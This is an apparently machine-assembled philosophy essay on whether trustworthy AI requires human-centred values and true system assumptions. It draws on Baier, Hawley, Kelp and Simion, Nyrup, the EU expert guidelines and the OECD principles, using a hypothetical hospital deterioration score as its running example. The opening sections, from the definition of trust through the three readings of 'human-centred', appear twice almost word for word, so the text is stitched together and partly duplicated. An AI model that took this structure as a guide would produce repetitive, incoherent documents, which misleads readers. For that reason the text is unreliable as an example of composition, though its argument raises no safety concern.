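# Whether AI trustworthiness depends on human-centred values and true system assumptions

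## What it means to trust an AI output

Governments and researchers call an AI system trustworthy when it deserves the confidence of the people who act on its outputs. These outputs may be scores, predictions, recommendations or text, and people now act on them in hospitals, banks, courts and welfare offices. Acting on an output can be a mistake either because the system rests on assumptions that are false where people use it, or because it serves ends that are not theirs. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about whether a trustworthy system must be free of both faults, and the disagreement matters most when an output replaces somebody's judgement instead of informing it.

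In a hypothetical hospital ward, software reads each patient's record every hour and produces a score from 0 to 100, which staff take to be the percentage chance that the patient will get dangerously worse within a day. When a score passes 30, the intensive care team comes to see the patient. One night a nurse thinks a 71-year-old man is getting worse because he is vague, his skin is clammy and he has stopped joking with her, but his score is 6.

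If about six of every hundred patients who score 6 do get dangerously worse, the score is accurate in one ordinary sense, but this man may still be one of the six.

An AI output may rest on false assumptions. Suppose that on short-staffed nights, hospital staff copy a patient's last breathing rate forward instead of counting again. The AI's output of 6 then describes the patient as he was at dinner time. This could easily go unnoticed in an accuracy figure averaged across the whole hospital and all its nights.

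Whose ends the output serves depends partly on why someone set the threshold at 30. The hospital may have chosen it to catch as many deteriorating patients as possible, or to keep the number of call-outs within what one team can handle. The patient would probably prefer a lower threshold. The reason for the choice doesn't change the output of 6, but it might affect what happens to him.

It also matters who decides. If the nurse can call the team whenever she is worried, the score is advice. If the team comes only for scores above 30, the score determines what is done, rather than her judgement, which is what "override" means here. There are several kinds of override, and they raise different objections.

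Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A score can be accurate and rest on sound assumptions, yet benefit the hospital's budget to the patient's detriment. A score can also be six hours out of date even if the people who designed it wanted only to help the patient.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

The simplest of the three ideas is reliance. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, for whom relying on something to behave in a certain way means acting on the supposition that it will. People rely on seat belts and heating systems this way. The nurse relies on the score if she moves on to the next bed because of it, even if she privately doubts it.

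Trust is reliance plus what Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call an "extra factor", and philosophers disagree about what that factor is. For Annette Baier, as discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, it is goodwill. On her view, I trust you when I count on you to look after something because you wish me well, and not merely because you are afraid of me. Katherine Hawley replaced goodwill with a commitment. Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, requires only that we rely on the other party to do something and believe they ought to do it. Paul Faulkner distinguishes two kinds of trust. "Predictive" trust adds to reliance only the belief that the other party will deliver, while "affective" trust also involves expecting them to deliver because they ought to.

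*Trustworthy AI* (Kelp and Simion, 2024) retells an example from Hawley to distinguish predictive from normative expectations. A colleague, John, brings extra sandwiches to work every day. After enough days, you can reasonably count on them and leave your own lunch at home. This expectation is predictive because it rests on John's track record. If he has none to spare one day, you will be disappointed, but you have no grounds to feel betrayed, because he never committed to feeding you. A normative expectation would require a norm that gives John a duty to bring the sandwiches, and there is no such norm here.

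A small change to the story adds something like a commitment. In an earlier version, from 2014, Hawley imagined that the two colleagues regularly enjoy eating together, that one describes the next day's plans and that the other says how much they are looking forward to it. An apology is then in order if no lunch appears. The food can be supplied just as regularly in both versions, but what one person owes the other differs, and no amount of extra data on past lunches would reveal that difference.

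The same distinction applies on the ward. A good record over ten thousand patients entitles the nurse to predict that the score will do well on the next one, but does not by itself entitle her to expect this as something owed to her or to the patient. That expectation is justified only if good performance is owed by the company that sold the software, the hospital that installed it or, on Kelp and Simion's account, the software itself, because of what it is for.

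Trustworthiness is the property that makes a person or a system deserve trust, and it does not depend on whether anyone trusts them. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without a medical qualification. Alemi's patients very likely trusted a doctor who did not deserve it. Conversely, Kelp and Simion imagine a perfectly trustworthy person whom a joker has surrounded with misleading evidence of bad faith. People who see that evidence should not trust the person, even though the person is trustworthy. A survey of how much people trust AI therefore does not measure how trustworthy AI is.

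Hawley (2015), in *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, observed that trustworthiness first brings to mind honesty and goodwill, but that it requires competence just as much. A schemer is untrustworthy, but so is a very nice person who cannot say no, takes on too much and does careless work. Hawley thought many of us fail in this honest way far more often than through deceit. The comparison with software is rough but useful, because a system can let people down either by serving somebody else's interests or because its builders meant well but made false assumptions about the world.

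Hawley also limited what trustworthiness requires. *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence* gives the example of a colleague who does not remind you about a meeting. She had no obligation to, so her silence does not count against her. Hawley (2020) generalised the point in *How To Be Trustworthy*, arguing that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, not meeting every expectation other people form. Suppose the nurse expects the ward's score to pick up strokes, but nobody ever offered it for that purpose. On Hawley's terms, a missed stroke would not show that the score was untrustworthy. It might count against a hospital that put the score on every screen without saying what it covered.

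It helps to say what one trusts a thing to do. Durán and Pozzi give the example of a physician, whom one might trust to prescribe medicine but not to repair a car. Similarly, an AI's score could deserve trust for ranking the patients on a ward by urgency but not for estimating any one patient's chances.

### What a system assumes

A system assumption is anything that must hold in the world for an output to mean what its users take it to mean. Designers may have written it down. Often nobody did, because the software learned a pattern from old records and the pattern depends on conditions that no one thought to list. Most assumptions that cause trouble concern one of four things:

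- What the data record. The software may have learned that patients without a recent blood test are usually fine, because doctors do not order tests for people who look well. On a night when the laboratory is shut, a missing test means only that the laboratory is shut.
- What the score stands for. The staff read the number as the chance of getting dangerously worse. Hospitals do not record "dangerously worse", so the developers may have trained the software to predict transfers to intensive care, and transfers depend on free beds as well as on illness. A measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters is a proxy.
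- Whether new cases resemble old ones. A model that learned from a city hospital with few patients over 80 may go astray in a seaside town full of pensioners.
- How people will use the output. NarxCare, a scoring system in wide use in the United States, estimates a patient's risk of misusing opioid painkillers. Durán and Pozzi point out that the score affects how far a physician believes what the patient says. If the designers expected doctors to weigh the number against the patient's own account of the pain, that expectation fails once the number has coloured how they hear the account.

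The last of these fits the definition as well as the others do, though it is easy to leave out because it concerns people and not the software. An output that was sound as one item among several can mislead once ward staff treat it as decisive.

A false assumption does not always make an output wrong. If the breathing rate that the night staff copied forward happens to match the man's real one, the output of 6 is correct and the nurse who relied on it was lucky.

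### Three readings of "human-centred"

"Human-centred" can mean that a system serves its users' interests, that it respects the rights of everyone it affects, whether or not they use it, or that it leaves decisions to people. I'll call these the interests, rights and decisions readings.

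## What it means to trust an AI output

Governments and researchers use the term "trustworthy AI" for systems that deserve the confidence of the people who act on their outputs. These outputs may be scores, predictions, recommendations or text, and people now act on them in hospitals, banks, courts and welfare offices. Acting on an output can be a mistake because the system rests on assumptions that are false where people use it, or because it serves ends that are not theirs. Whether a trustworthy system must be free of both faults is an open question, and it matters most when an output replaces a person's judgement instead of informing it.

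On a hypothetical hospital ward, software reads each patient's record every hour and produces a score from 0 to 100, which the staff take to be the percentage chance that the patient will get dangerously worse within a day. When a score passes 30, the intensive care team comes to see the patient. One night a nurse thinks a 71-year-old man is getting worse, but his score is 6. He is vague, his skin is clammy and he has stopped joking with her.

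If about six of every hundred patients who score 6 get dangerously worse, the score is accurate in one ordinary sense, but this man may still be one of the six.

An AI output may rest on false assumptions. Suppose a hospital's system assumes that every breathing rate it receives is a new count, but on short-staffed nights the staff copy the last rate forward instead of counting again. An output of 6 would then describe a patient as he was at dinner time, when his breathing was last counted. An accuracy figure for the whole hospital could easily hide this.

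Someone chose 30 as the threshold, and that choice affects whose ends the output serves. The hospital may have picked it to catch as many failing patients as possible, or to keep the number of call-outs within what one team can handle. The patient would probably prefer a lower threshold.

The score is advice if the nurse can call the team whenever she is worried. If the team comes only for scores above 30, the score overrides her judgement, meaning that it determines what happens in place of her judgement. There are several kinds of override, and they raise different objections.

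Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A score can be accurate and rest on sound assumptions, yet still serve the hospital's budget over the patient's interests. It can also be six hours out of date even if the people who made it wanted only what was good for the patient.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, follow the philosopher Sanford Goldberg in saying that to rely on something to behave in a certain way is to act on the supposition that it will. People rely on seat belts and heating systems in this sense. The nurse relies on the score if she moves on to the next bed because of it, even if she privately doubts it.

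Trust is reliance plus what Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call an "extra factor", and philosophers have not agreed on what that factor is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Annette Baier took it to be goodwill. On her view, to trust people is to count on them to look after something because they wish you well, not merely because they fear you. Katherine Hawley replaced goodwill with a commitment. Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, requires only that you rely on the other party to do something and believe they ought to do it. Paul Faulkner allows for two kinds of trust. "Predictive" trust adds to reliance only the belief that the other party will do what you rely on them to do, while in "affective" trust you also expect them to do it because they ought to.

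*Trustworthy AI* (Kelp and Simion, 2024) retells a case from Hawley that separates predicting what someone will do from being entitled to expect it. A colleague called John brings extra sandwiches to work every day, and after enough days you can reasonably count on them and leave your own lunch at home. If John turns up one day with nothing to spare, you will be hungry and disappointed, but you have no grounds to feel betrayed, because he never undertook to feed you. Kelp and Simion distinguish predictive expectations, which rest on a track record, from normative expectations, which rest on a norm that gives someone a duty. Your expectation of John is only predictive, because no norm obliges him to bring you lunch.

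In a slightly different version of the story from 2014, Hawley imagined that the two colleagues regularly enjoy eating together, and that one describes the next day's plans while the other says they are looking forward to it. This creates something like a commitment, so an apology would be due if no lunch appeared. The food can arrive just as regularly in both versions, so no amount of data on past lunches would reveal the difference in what one colleague owes the other.

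On the ward, too, a good record over ten thousand patients entitles the nurse to predict that the score will do well on the next one, but does not by itself entitle her to expect this as something owed to her or to the patient. She is entitled to expect that only if someone or something owes it, whether the company that sold the software, the hospital that installed it or, on Kelp and Simion's own account, the software itself, because of what it is for.

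Trustworthiness is the property that makes a person or a system deserve trust. It doesn't depend on how anyone feels, so a survey of how much people trust AI doesn't measure how trustworthy AI is. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without a medical qualification. Alemi's patients very likely trusted a doctor who did not deserve it. Kelp and Simion imagine the opposite case, in which a joker surrounds a perfectly trustworthy person with misleading evidence of bad faith. Nobody who sees that evidence should trust the person, even though the person is still trustworthy.

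In *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, Hawley (2015) observed that trustworthiness depends on competence as much as on honesty and goodwill, though the latter two come to mind first. A schemer is untrustworthy, but so is a very nice person who cannot say no, takes on too much and hands in slapdash work. Hawley thought many people fail in this second way much more often than through deceit. The parallel with software is rough but useful. A system can let people down because it serves somebody else, or because its builders meant well but made false assumptions about the world.

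Hawley also limited what trustworthiness demands. If a colleague had no obligation to remind you about a meeting, her failure to do so does not count against her. *How To Be Trustworthy* (Hawley, 2020) generalises this point, arguing that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, not meeting every expectation that other people form. On this view, if the nurse expects the ward's score to detect strokes but nobody ever offered it for that purpose, a missed stroke would not show that the score was untrustworthy. It might instead reflect badly on the hospital, if it put the score on every screen without explaining what it covered.

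It helps to specify what one trusts an AI output to do. A score could deserve trust for ranking the patients on a ward by urgency but not for estimating any one patient's chances.

### What a system assumes

A system assumption is anything that must hold in the world for an output to mean what its users take it to mean. Designers may have written it down. Often nobody did, because the software learned a pattern from old records and the pattern depends on conditions that no one thought to list. The main types concern four things:

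- What the data record. The software may have learned that patients without a recent blood test are usually fine, because doctors do not order tests for people who look well. On a night when the laboratory is shut, a missing test means only that the laboratory is shut.
- What the score stands for. The staff read the number as the chance of getting dangerously worse. Hospitals do not record "dangerously worse", so the developers may have trained the software to predict transfers to intensive care, and transfers depend on free beds as well as on illness. A measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters is a proxy.
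- Whether new cases resemble old ones. A model that learned from a city hospital with few patients over 80 may go astray in a seaside town full of pensioners.
- How people will use the output. NarxCare, a scoring system in wide use in the United States, estimates a patient's risk of misusing pain medication. Durán and Pozzi point out that the score affects how far a physician believes what the patient says. If the designers expected doctors to weigh the number against the patient's own account of the pain, that expectation fails once the number has coloured how they hear the account.

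Assumptions about how an output will be used are easy to leave out because they concern people rather than the software. But an output that is sound as one piece of evidence among several can mislead once ward staff treat it as conclusive.

An output can be correct even if it rests on a false assumption. If the breathing rate that the night staff copied forward happens to match the man's real one, the 6 is correct and the nurse who relied on it was lucky.

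### Three readings of "human-centred"

"Human-centred" can mean that a system serves the interests of its users (the "interests" reading), that it respects the rights of everyone it affects, including people who never use it (the "rights" reading), or that it leaves decisions with people (the "decisions" reading).

These readings conflict on the ward. Setting a high score threshold reduces the workload of the intensive care team, who are users, but puts more risk on patients, who are not. A rule that sends the team out automatically could treat every patient fairly but leave the nurse no say. And if the score turned out to be better than the nurses at spotting failing patients, leaving the decision with the nurse would satisfy the decisions reading, but more patients would die.

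The phrase spread through policy in the spring of 2019, in all three readings. In a communication that year, the European Commission described AI as a tool that has to serve people, with human well-being as the final aim, which widens the interests reading from users to people in general. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an independent expert group that the Commission had appointed, gave more detail. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. It held that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements. Human agency and oversight fits the decisions reading, privacy and non-discrimination fit the rights reading, and societal and environmental well-being fits a very broad version of the interests reading that includes future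 generations. Transparency and accountability support all of these. Under technical robustness and data governance, the group also asked for accuracy, reliability and good data, which covers part of what a system assumes.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called its guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy. Legislators still cited the guidelines in recital 27 of the European Union's AI Act, as non-binding principles that contribute to "trustworthy and human-centric AI".

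The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, adopted on 22 May 2019, six weeks after the guidelines, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is a political commitment with no legal force. The original heading of principle 1.2 was "Human-centred values and fairness". The May 2024 revision moved "human-centred values" from the heading to the body, so that developers and operators should now respect "the rule of law, human rights, democratic and human-centred values" throughout a system's life. The examples include dignity, individual autonomy, privacy and labour rights, so this is mostly the rights reading.

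The OECD also changed its wording on decisions. It used to ask for safeguards such as "capacity for human determination", and now asks for "capacity for human agency and oversight". Determining an outcome means deciding it, but a person can oversee a process that decides by itself, so the OECD arguably now asks for a little less. However, the 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks undue harm, which is the reverse of what happens to the nurse. The revised principle 1.2 also covers risks from uses outside a system's intended purpose, which puts an assumption about use under a heading about values.

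### The two conditions

The expert group and the OECD both ask for sound engineering and human values, but listing requirements doesn't show that each one is needed. The claim to test is that trustworthiness depends on two conditions. The assumptions condition holds when the system assumptions behind an output are true where people rely on that output. The values condition holds when the system is human-centred on at least one of the three readings.

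Each condition may be necessary, in which case no output that fails it deserves trust. The two may be sufficient together. Or a condition may be desirable but irrelevant to trustworthiness. One clear counterexample would refute a claim that a condition is necessary. A tide table is a possible counterexample for the values condition, since it has nothing in particular to do with anyone's rights, yet sailors seem right to use it. The obvious reply is that sailors only rely on the table and do not trust it, so the dispute is about what trust requires beyond reliance.

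The definition of a system assumption greatly weakens one objection to joint sufficiency, which is that a system with true assumptions and decent aims could still predict badly. If the nurse takes a 6 to mean six in a hundred, then one of the assumptions that must be true is that the figure is roughly six in a hundred. A weak score misleads nobody if everyone knows it is weak. The answer may also depend on whether the nurse can ignore a bad score or must follow it under a fixed rule, since being able to ignore it gives some protection.

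No single kind of evidence can settle these questions. Philosophical argument can refute a claim of necessity with one good counterexample, and formal proof can show that certain demands are incompatible, but neither shows how often the problem arises in practice. Experiments can test how changing one feature of advice affects whether people follow it, but not whether they ought to, and the volunteers rarely face real stakes, such as a patient getting worse. Studies of systems in use do involve real patients, but a hospital that installs a scoring system tends to change its alarms, staffing and routines at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change had which effect. Public inquiries and courts can often compel documents and witnesses, so they can find out what developers knew and what managers told their staff. But they usually start from a disaster or a complaint, so they cannot show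 how many systems with the same flaw did no harm.

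## Arguments over whether trustworthy AI must serve human values

Some philosophers think software cannot be trustworthy at all, because in their view trust belongs between people. They accept that software can be accurate and that people often do well to use it. But if they are right, it makes little sense to ask whether software needs human-centred values to be trustworthy, and anyone worried about whose goals an output serves should look at the people behind the software.

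### Whether anyone can trust software

The argument usually starts from Baier's goodwill account, which holds that counting on someone's dependable habits is reliance but not trust. Hatherley's *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020) illustrates the difference with two examples. Stan, a thief, has watched a wealthy homeowner leave at 9am and return at 7pm every Monday for a month, and he is relying on her to do so again so that he can burgle her house. Brendan has a painful chronic illness and relies on the GP who has supported him for 15 years. Both men rely on someone who has been consistent in the past, but only Brendan trusts that person.

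Hatherley argues that software lacks anything that could distinguish trust from reliance. It has no motives, so it has no goodwill towards the people who rely on it. If trust instead means expecting someone to do what they ought to do, the trusted party must be able to have obligations and be blamed for breaking them. When a diagnostic system misdiagnoses a patient who then dies, people hold the designers, the hospital or the supervising clinician responsible. Hatherley concludes that calling AI trustworthy only means that it is reliable, and would prefer the European Union's expert group to say "reliable AI".

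*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) reaches the same conclusion by listing what trust involves. To trust someone, you must be confident that they will act, believe them competent, and be vulnerable to what they do. They must also be capable of betraying you, and you must think they act from goodwill or from a commitment to you. Ryan grants that people can meet the first three conditions with AI. Some theorists consider these sufficient and count a well-founded prediction as trust. Ryan answers with the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour, and he could disappoint them, but he could not betray them because they never trusted him.

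The argument has three premises:

1. Something can be trustworthy only if people can trust it, and not merely rely on it.
2. To trust something is to count on its goodwill, or on its answering for what it ought to do.
3. Present-day AI has no goodwill and cannot answer for anything.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Kelp and Simion point out that people say they trust their own car, because it is almost new and well maintained, and distrust a neighbour's old one that has not passed a safety test in years. People also call data and statistical methods trustworthy. If the second premise is true, they are all mistaken, and its defenders need to explain why the mistake is so common. Ryan accepts that people can say they trust artefacts, but calls this misplaced trust and thinks it does harm when the artefact is AI. For example, a car manufacturer could use the apparent independence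 of its self-driving software to deny responsibility for a crash.

Ordinary usage is fairly weak evidence. People also call cars stubborn, and nobody concludes that cars have wills. Potter's employer is also a poor comparison for software. His staff have reason to be wary of him because only fear keeps his hostile motives in check. A car has no such motives, so its lack of goodwill alone is no reason to be wary of it. The company that updates the car's software may be more like the employer.

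Kelp and Simion also argue on practical grounds that an account of trustworthiness should allow AI to qualify. They say that AI is now much better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, and that people may refuse to rely on it if they do not trust it. This shows that it would be useful for patients to trust good diagnostic software, but not that the software meets the requirements of trust. Patients who learned how accurate the software was might also be willing to rely on it without trusting it.

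A better way to resist the second premise is to say what trusting a machine consists of. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reply to Hatherley that trusting a medical AI can mean relying on it with little monitoring of what makes it trustworthy. On that account, the nurse trusts the ward's score once she stops checking it against the patient, whatever she thinks about its motives. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that medical AI qualifies even under at least one account of trust between agents.

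On the goodwill view, human values still matter, but trust requires more than human-centred design can supply. Hatherley quotes the political theorist Russell Hardin, who would not trust a fully programmed automaton even if it were programmed to discover and serve his interests. Ryan accepts that people can trust the companies and individuals behind AI. On this view, eBay's users rely on its website but trust the company. The assumptions condition then applies to the software, and the values condition to its makers.

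### Obligations that come from a function

Kelp and Simion were defending their account from *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023), where they objected that official lists of what makes AI trustworthy, such as safety, justice and human-centredness, never explain why those properties belong on the list. They wanted one underlying property that would explain the rest and apply to a factory robot as well as to a person. Goodwill does not meet this requirement, since it seems possible to ask whether a factory robot is trustworthy without first settling whether it has a will.

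Simion and Kelp also consider Hawley's view that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. Software makes no promises, but its design might commit it to doing certain things. They object that a cancer detector whose design left it unable to recognise the simplest, most common tumours could still do everything its design committed it to. On this view, it would be just as trustworthy as a detector that finds them. One could reply that every cancer detector is committed to finding common tumours simply because it is a cancer detector. But if commitments come from designs, this one would have to come from a design for cancer detectors in general, and no such design exists. They add that a self-driving car that refused to commit to taking anyone anywhere would never break a commitment, yet nobody would call it trustworthy.

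Their own account replaces commitments with obligations, in four steps:

1. To be trustworthy at a task is to have a strong disposition to meet one's obligations to do it. The stronger the disposition, the more trustworthy the person or thing. Context settles how strong is strong enough and which tasks matter, so a doctor's patients and her hospital's stakeholders may have different tasks in mind when they call her trustworthy.
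2. Anything with a function has norms that go with it. A heart that stops pumping blood is malfunctioning, and this is true even though hearts have no psychology.
3. An artefact can get a function from its designers' intentions. It can also get one from past success, when earlier things of its type did something beneficial and this helps explain why the type still exists. A knife usually has the function of cutting in both ways.
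4. When the two conflict, the function acquired through past success prevails. Simion and Kelp's reason is that reliably doing the job comes first for anything that has a job, and a design can fail to deliver that.

In the cancer detector example, the designers intended the detector to work in a way that misses common tumours. It works that way, so it meets the obligations that come from its design. But hospitals still have cancer detectors because earlier ones found tumours and patients benefited, and that history gives this detector an obligation to find tumours too. The obligation from past success takes priority, and the detector does not meet it, so on this account a normal detector is more trustworthy.

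On Simion and Kelp's account, AI should be safe, just and human-centred only insofar as this is part of its function, meaning the way of working that explains its continued existence. They treat explanations similarly. A credit-scoring system plausibly ought to give reasons, because people whose mortgage applications fail need to know how to improve their scores, but a diagnostic system need not explain its diagnoses to patients, who would understand little of a complicated one anyway. By this standard, a tide table would be trustworthy if it reliably gave the right times, and no one's rights would need to be considered. Sailors would do more than rely on it, because the table ought to be right, which gives them a normative expectation as well as a prediction.

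It is less clear how well the account handles false assumptions. Kelp and Simion hold that a thing with a function ought to fulfil it when working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody installs breaks no obligation. If ward staff copy old breathing rates forward on a short-staffed night, conditions are arguably not normal for the ward's score, so the score could mislead the nurse without breaking any obligation. To protect her, someone would have to tell her what the normal conditions are and when they no longer hold.

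Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, doubts that functions create obligations. Choi imagines a woman whom a bioengineer created with a mind set on navigating vehicles, and whose skill at it has kept her alive. She has a function by design and by past success, yet she has no duty to navigate. Kelp and Simion's example of the uninstalled satnav shows when a function's norms apply, but it doesn't explain why they amount to obligations. They could reply that these norms are the modest kind that also apply to hearts. Choi's navigator would then be no counterexample, since a person, unlike a heart, can decline a function. But a failing heart does not wrong anybody, and such modest norms seem too weak to support the sense that someone has let you down.

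Choi also argues that a device that does useful work beyond its obligations seems at least as trustworthy as one that only meets them. Kelp and Simion reply, plausibly, that parents may prefer a nursery that hands out stickers every Friday, but it is no more trustworthy than one that doesn't.

### Recommenders and credit scores

More damaging examples come from systems that do their jobs very well. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, discusses YouTube's recommender, the software that suggests what to watch next. YouTube optimised it to keep people watching, because that brings in advertising revenue. When the video most likely to keep a viewer watching differs from the one closest to their interests, the recommender favours the former. Carter cites research that links this to the disproportionate number of conspiracy videos it suggests. The recommender was designed to keep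 people watching and still exists because it does, so on Simion and Kelp's account it looks maximally trustworthy.

They could avoid this by counting only functions of representing the world correctly, such as identifying tumours or faces. But Carter points out that few AI systems have a function like that. AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system, has the function of writing computer programs that work. If only representational functions counted, AlphaCode would fail to be trustworthy for the same reason as the recommender, though nothing it does seems to justify that verdict.

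The philosopher Rune Nyrup raised the same objection and added the example of credit scores. Suppose a lender scores 10,000 applicants, 500 of whom belong to a minority group, and the score correctly predicts repayment for 95% of the majority and 60% of the minority. It is right about roughly 93% of all applicants, which may be enough to keep the lender's losses down. This can happen even if the lender's records are complete and accurate, because a model that maximises overall accuracy may treat a small group's distinctive patterns as noise. Lenders keep such models because they are accurate overall, so on the function account a biased score can be trustworthy.

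Nyrup thinks that adding fairness, or avoiding polarisation, to the functions of these systems would make the account's problems worse. Suppose one recommender's designers tried to reduce polarisation and managed it only slightly, while another's never tried. On this account the second would be more trustworthy, because it fulfils all its functions and the first falls short of one. Using people's preference for unbiased systems to explain why such systems survive doesn't help much either, since a biased system that convinced its users it was fair would survive just as well.

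Nyrup argues that Simion and Kelp go wrong by generalising from simple tools. A knife's function is to cut, and the person who needs to trust it usually wants to cut something. With AI, the person who needs to trust the system is often not the person it serves. Nyrup therefore keeps the idea that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet obligations, but bases an AI system's obligations on its role in a social practice, such as lending or medical diagnosis. They come from the norms that should govern that role, taking into account how the system changes the practice.

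A medical diagnosis directs treatment, and it also helps patients make informed choices about treatment and plan their lives. Software that cannot explain its findings does not undermine these uses as long as doctors understand the case well enough to explain it themselves. If doctors rely on the software so heavily that they lose that understanding, the software acquires an obligation to provide explanations. Simion and Kelp's account has no obvious way to generate an obligation that depends on whether doctors still understand their cases.

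In their reply to the symposium, Kelp and Simion accept the result about the recommender but deny that it is a problem. They say the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because it has no such function. They compare it to a "trustworthy gang member" who swiftly carries out a killing when his boss orders one. The killing is abhorrent, but he is still trustworthy as a gang member. They agree that the spread of conspiracy theories is a reason to change the recommender, use it with caution or not use it at all. But they say these moral norms govern what people do with the system and don't affect how trustworthy it is.

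Kelp and Simion also criticise Nyrup's alternative, arguing that if the recommender's social role is to suggest watchable videos, it may fill that role perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories. Nyrup recognised that some practices serve unjust ends, and suggested defining a social practice as something that benefits everyone or lets people hold each other accountable. Kelp and Simion reply that recommending videos might then not be a social practice. They also find it implausible that machines that have replaced factory workers are subject to moral norms just because they play human-like roles.

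Tying trustworthiness to a task does help their account. A viewer deciding whether to believe the next video can learn from it that the recommender is not trustworthy for that task, and Nyrup would give her the same advice. The comparison between the two recommenders also looks less odd, because the one that partly succeeds at reducing polarisation is somewhat trustworthy for that task, while the other isn't trustworthy for it at all.

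The example of the gang member helps them less. He is trustworthy to his boss, but learning that he is dependable gives the man he has orders to kill no reason to trust him. This suggests that whether something deserves your trust depends partly on whether its obligations favour you, which is close to the values condition on the interests reading. Past success raises a similar question, since it creates a function only if it was beneficial. The recommender's success has benefited YouTube and its advertisers, but critics dispute whether it has benefited viewers. Simion and Kelp do not specify whose benefit counts, and it is hard to see how they could without taking a position on values.

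One problem with the credit score concerns assumptions rather than values. A loan officer who assumes it is about equally accurate for everyone is wrong, and on Kelp and Simion's own terms the score is not trustworthy for predicting whether a minority applicant will repay. If the bank published both error rates and kept using the score, nobody would be misled about its accuracy, but 40% of minority applicants would still get a wrong prediction. The remaining objection is that this is unfair to them, which the assumptions condition cannot account for.

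Kelp and Simion's objection about factory machines seems weaker than it first appears. It isn't very strange to say that a robot arm fails to meet the norms of a welder's role if it swings into passing workers, even though nobody would hold it legally responsible. A more serious difficulty for Nyrup is that nobody can tell what the software's obligations are until someone decides which norms should govern lending or video recommendation. People who disagree about those norms will disagree about whether the software is trustworthy.

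Simion and Kelp have a good case that a system can be trustworthy at a narrow task without serving human values more generally, which counts against making the values condition necessary for every kind of trustworthiness. But viewers and loan applicants usually want to know whether trusting the system would be good for them, and the critics seem right that the system's fulfilling its function is not enough to show that. The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides think YouTube has reason to change its recommender, but it affects what a buyer can infer from the claim that a product is trustworthy.

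### Counting the people around the system

If moral norms apply mainly to the people who make and use AI, it might be better to assess those people along with the software. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, keeps Baier's requirement of goodwill but applies it to a network that includes designers, companies and legal institutions. The software must be reliable and the other agents trustworthy. This allows for trustworthy AI without attributing a will to software. Kelp and Simion object that a network can inflict systemic injustice, such as racism or sexism, even when all its members mean well and all its software is reliable. The credit score could be an example if the lender never thought to check its accuracy for each group.

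Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, revise the proposal, partly to say what happens when one part of the network is good and another is bad. They divide the network into technology, developers, the professionals who use the technology, and the social and legal system that deals with harm. They then rank the qualities that matter, with reliability at the top, and set a minimum for each, which may be higher in medicine than in sorting job applications. If any high-priority quality falls below its minimum, the network is untrustworthy, whatever its other merits. If all of them pass, an overall value comes from adding up a separate score for each quality:

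V = u₁(a₁) + u₂(a₂) + … + uₘ(aₘ)

Each *a* is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the network does on a quality, and each *u* is a rule for turning that number into a score. For reliability, Song and colleagues suggest squaring *a*. A fall in reliability from 0.95 to 0.90 then lowers the score from about 0.90 to 0.81, so small losses near the top lower the score more than they would under a linear rule.

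Song and colleagues test their method on two imaginary systems for detecting breast cancer. One is about 95% accurate, but its developers show no clear commitment to fairness or openness, doctors lack the training to interpret its results, and the law assigns no clear liability. The other is less than 70% accurate. Its developers are open about its faults and the law is adequate, but doctors still cannot evaluate its results. Song and colleagues judge both systems untrustworthy, and consider the less accurate one worse because they rank reliability highest.

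This roughly amounts to requiring both conditions, with more weight on the technical one. But the result depends mostly on that weighting, and Song and colleagues concede that many people might prefer the honest but inaccurate system. They say that changing the formula's parameters could put that system ahead, so the formula can't be used to decide which system to prefer. They also suggest that the inaccurate system might count as trustworthy if its developers stated its limits clearly and good liability rules protected patients. This is sensible, since a doctor who knows a detector misses many tumours won't take a clear scan as proof of health.

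The revised account also draws on the Confucian virtue of *xìn*, usually translated as trustworthiness, which involves judging whether one should still keep one's word. For example, someone who promised to help a friend and then learns that the friend has committed murder may be right to withhold the help. The gang member would lack this kind of trustworthiness, and so would software that reliably did whatever its function required.

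Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, apply a similar idea to assistants that plan and act on a user's behalf. They work for Google and Google DeepMind, which develop such assistants. They consider an assistant trustworthy if it can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with its users' values and interests. This, in their view, requires developers competent enough to build such an assistant and with the motives and commitments to align it with users.

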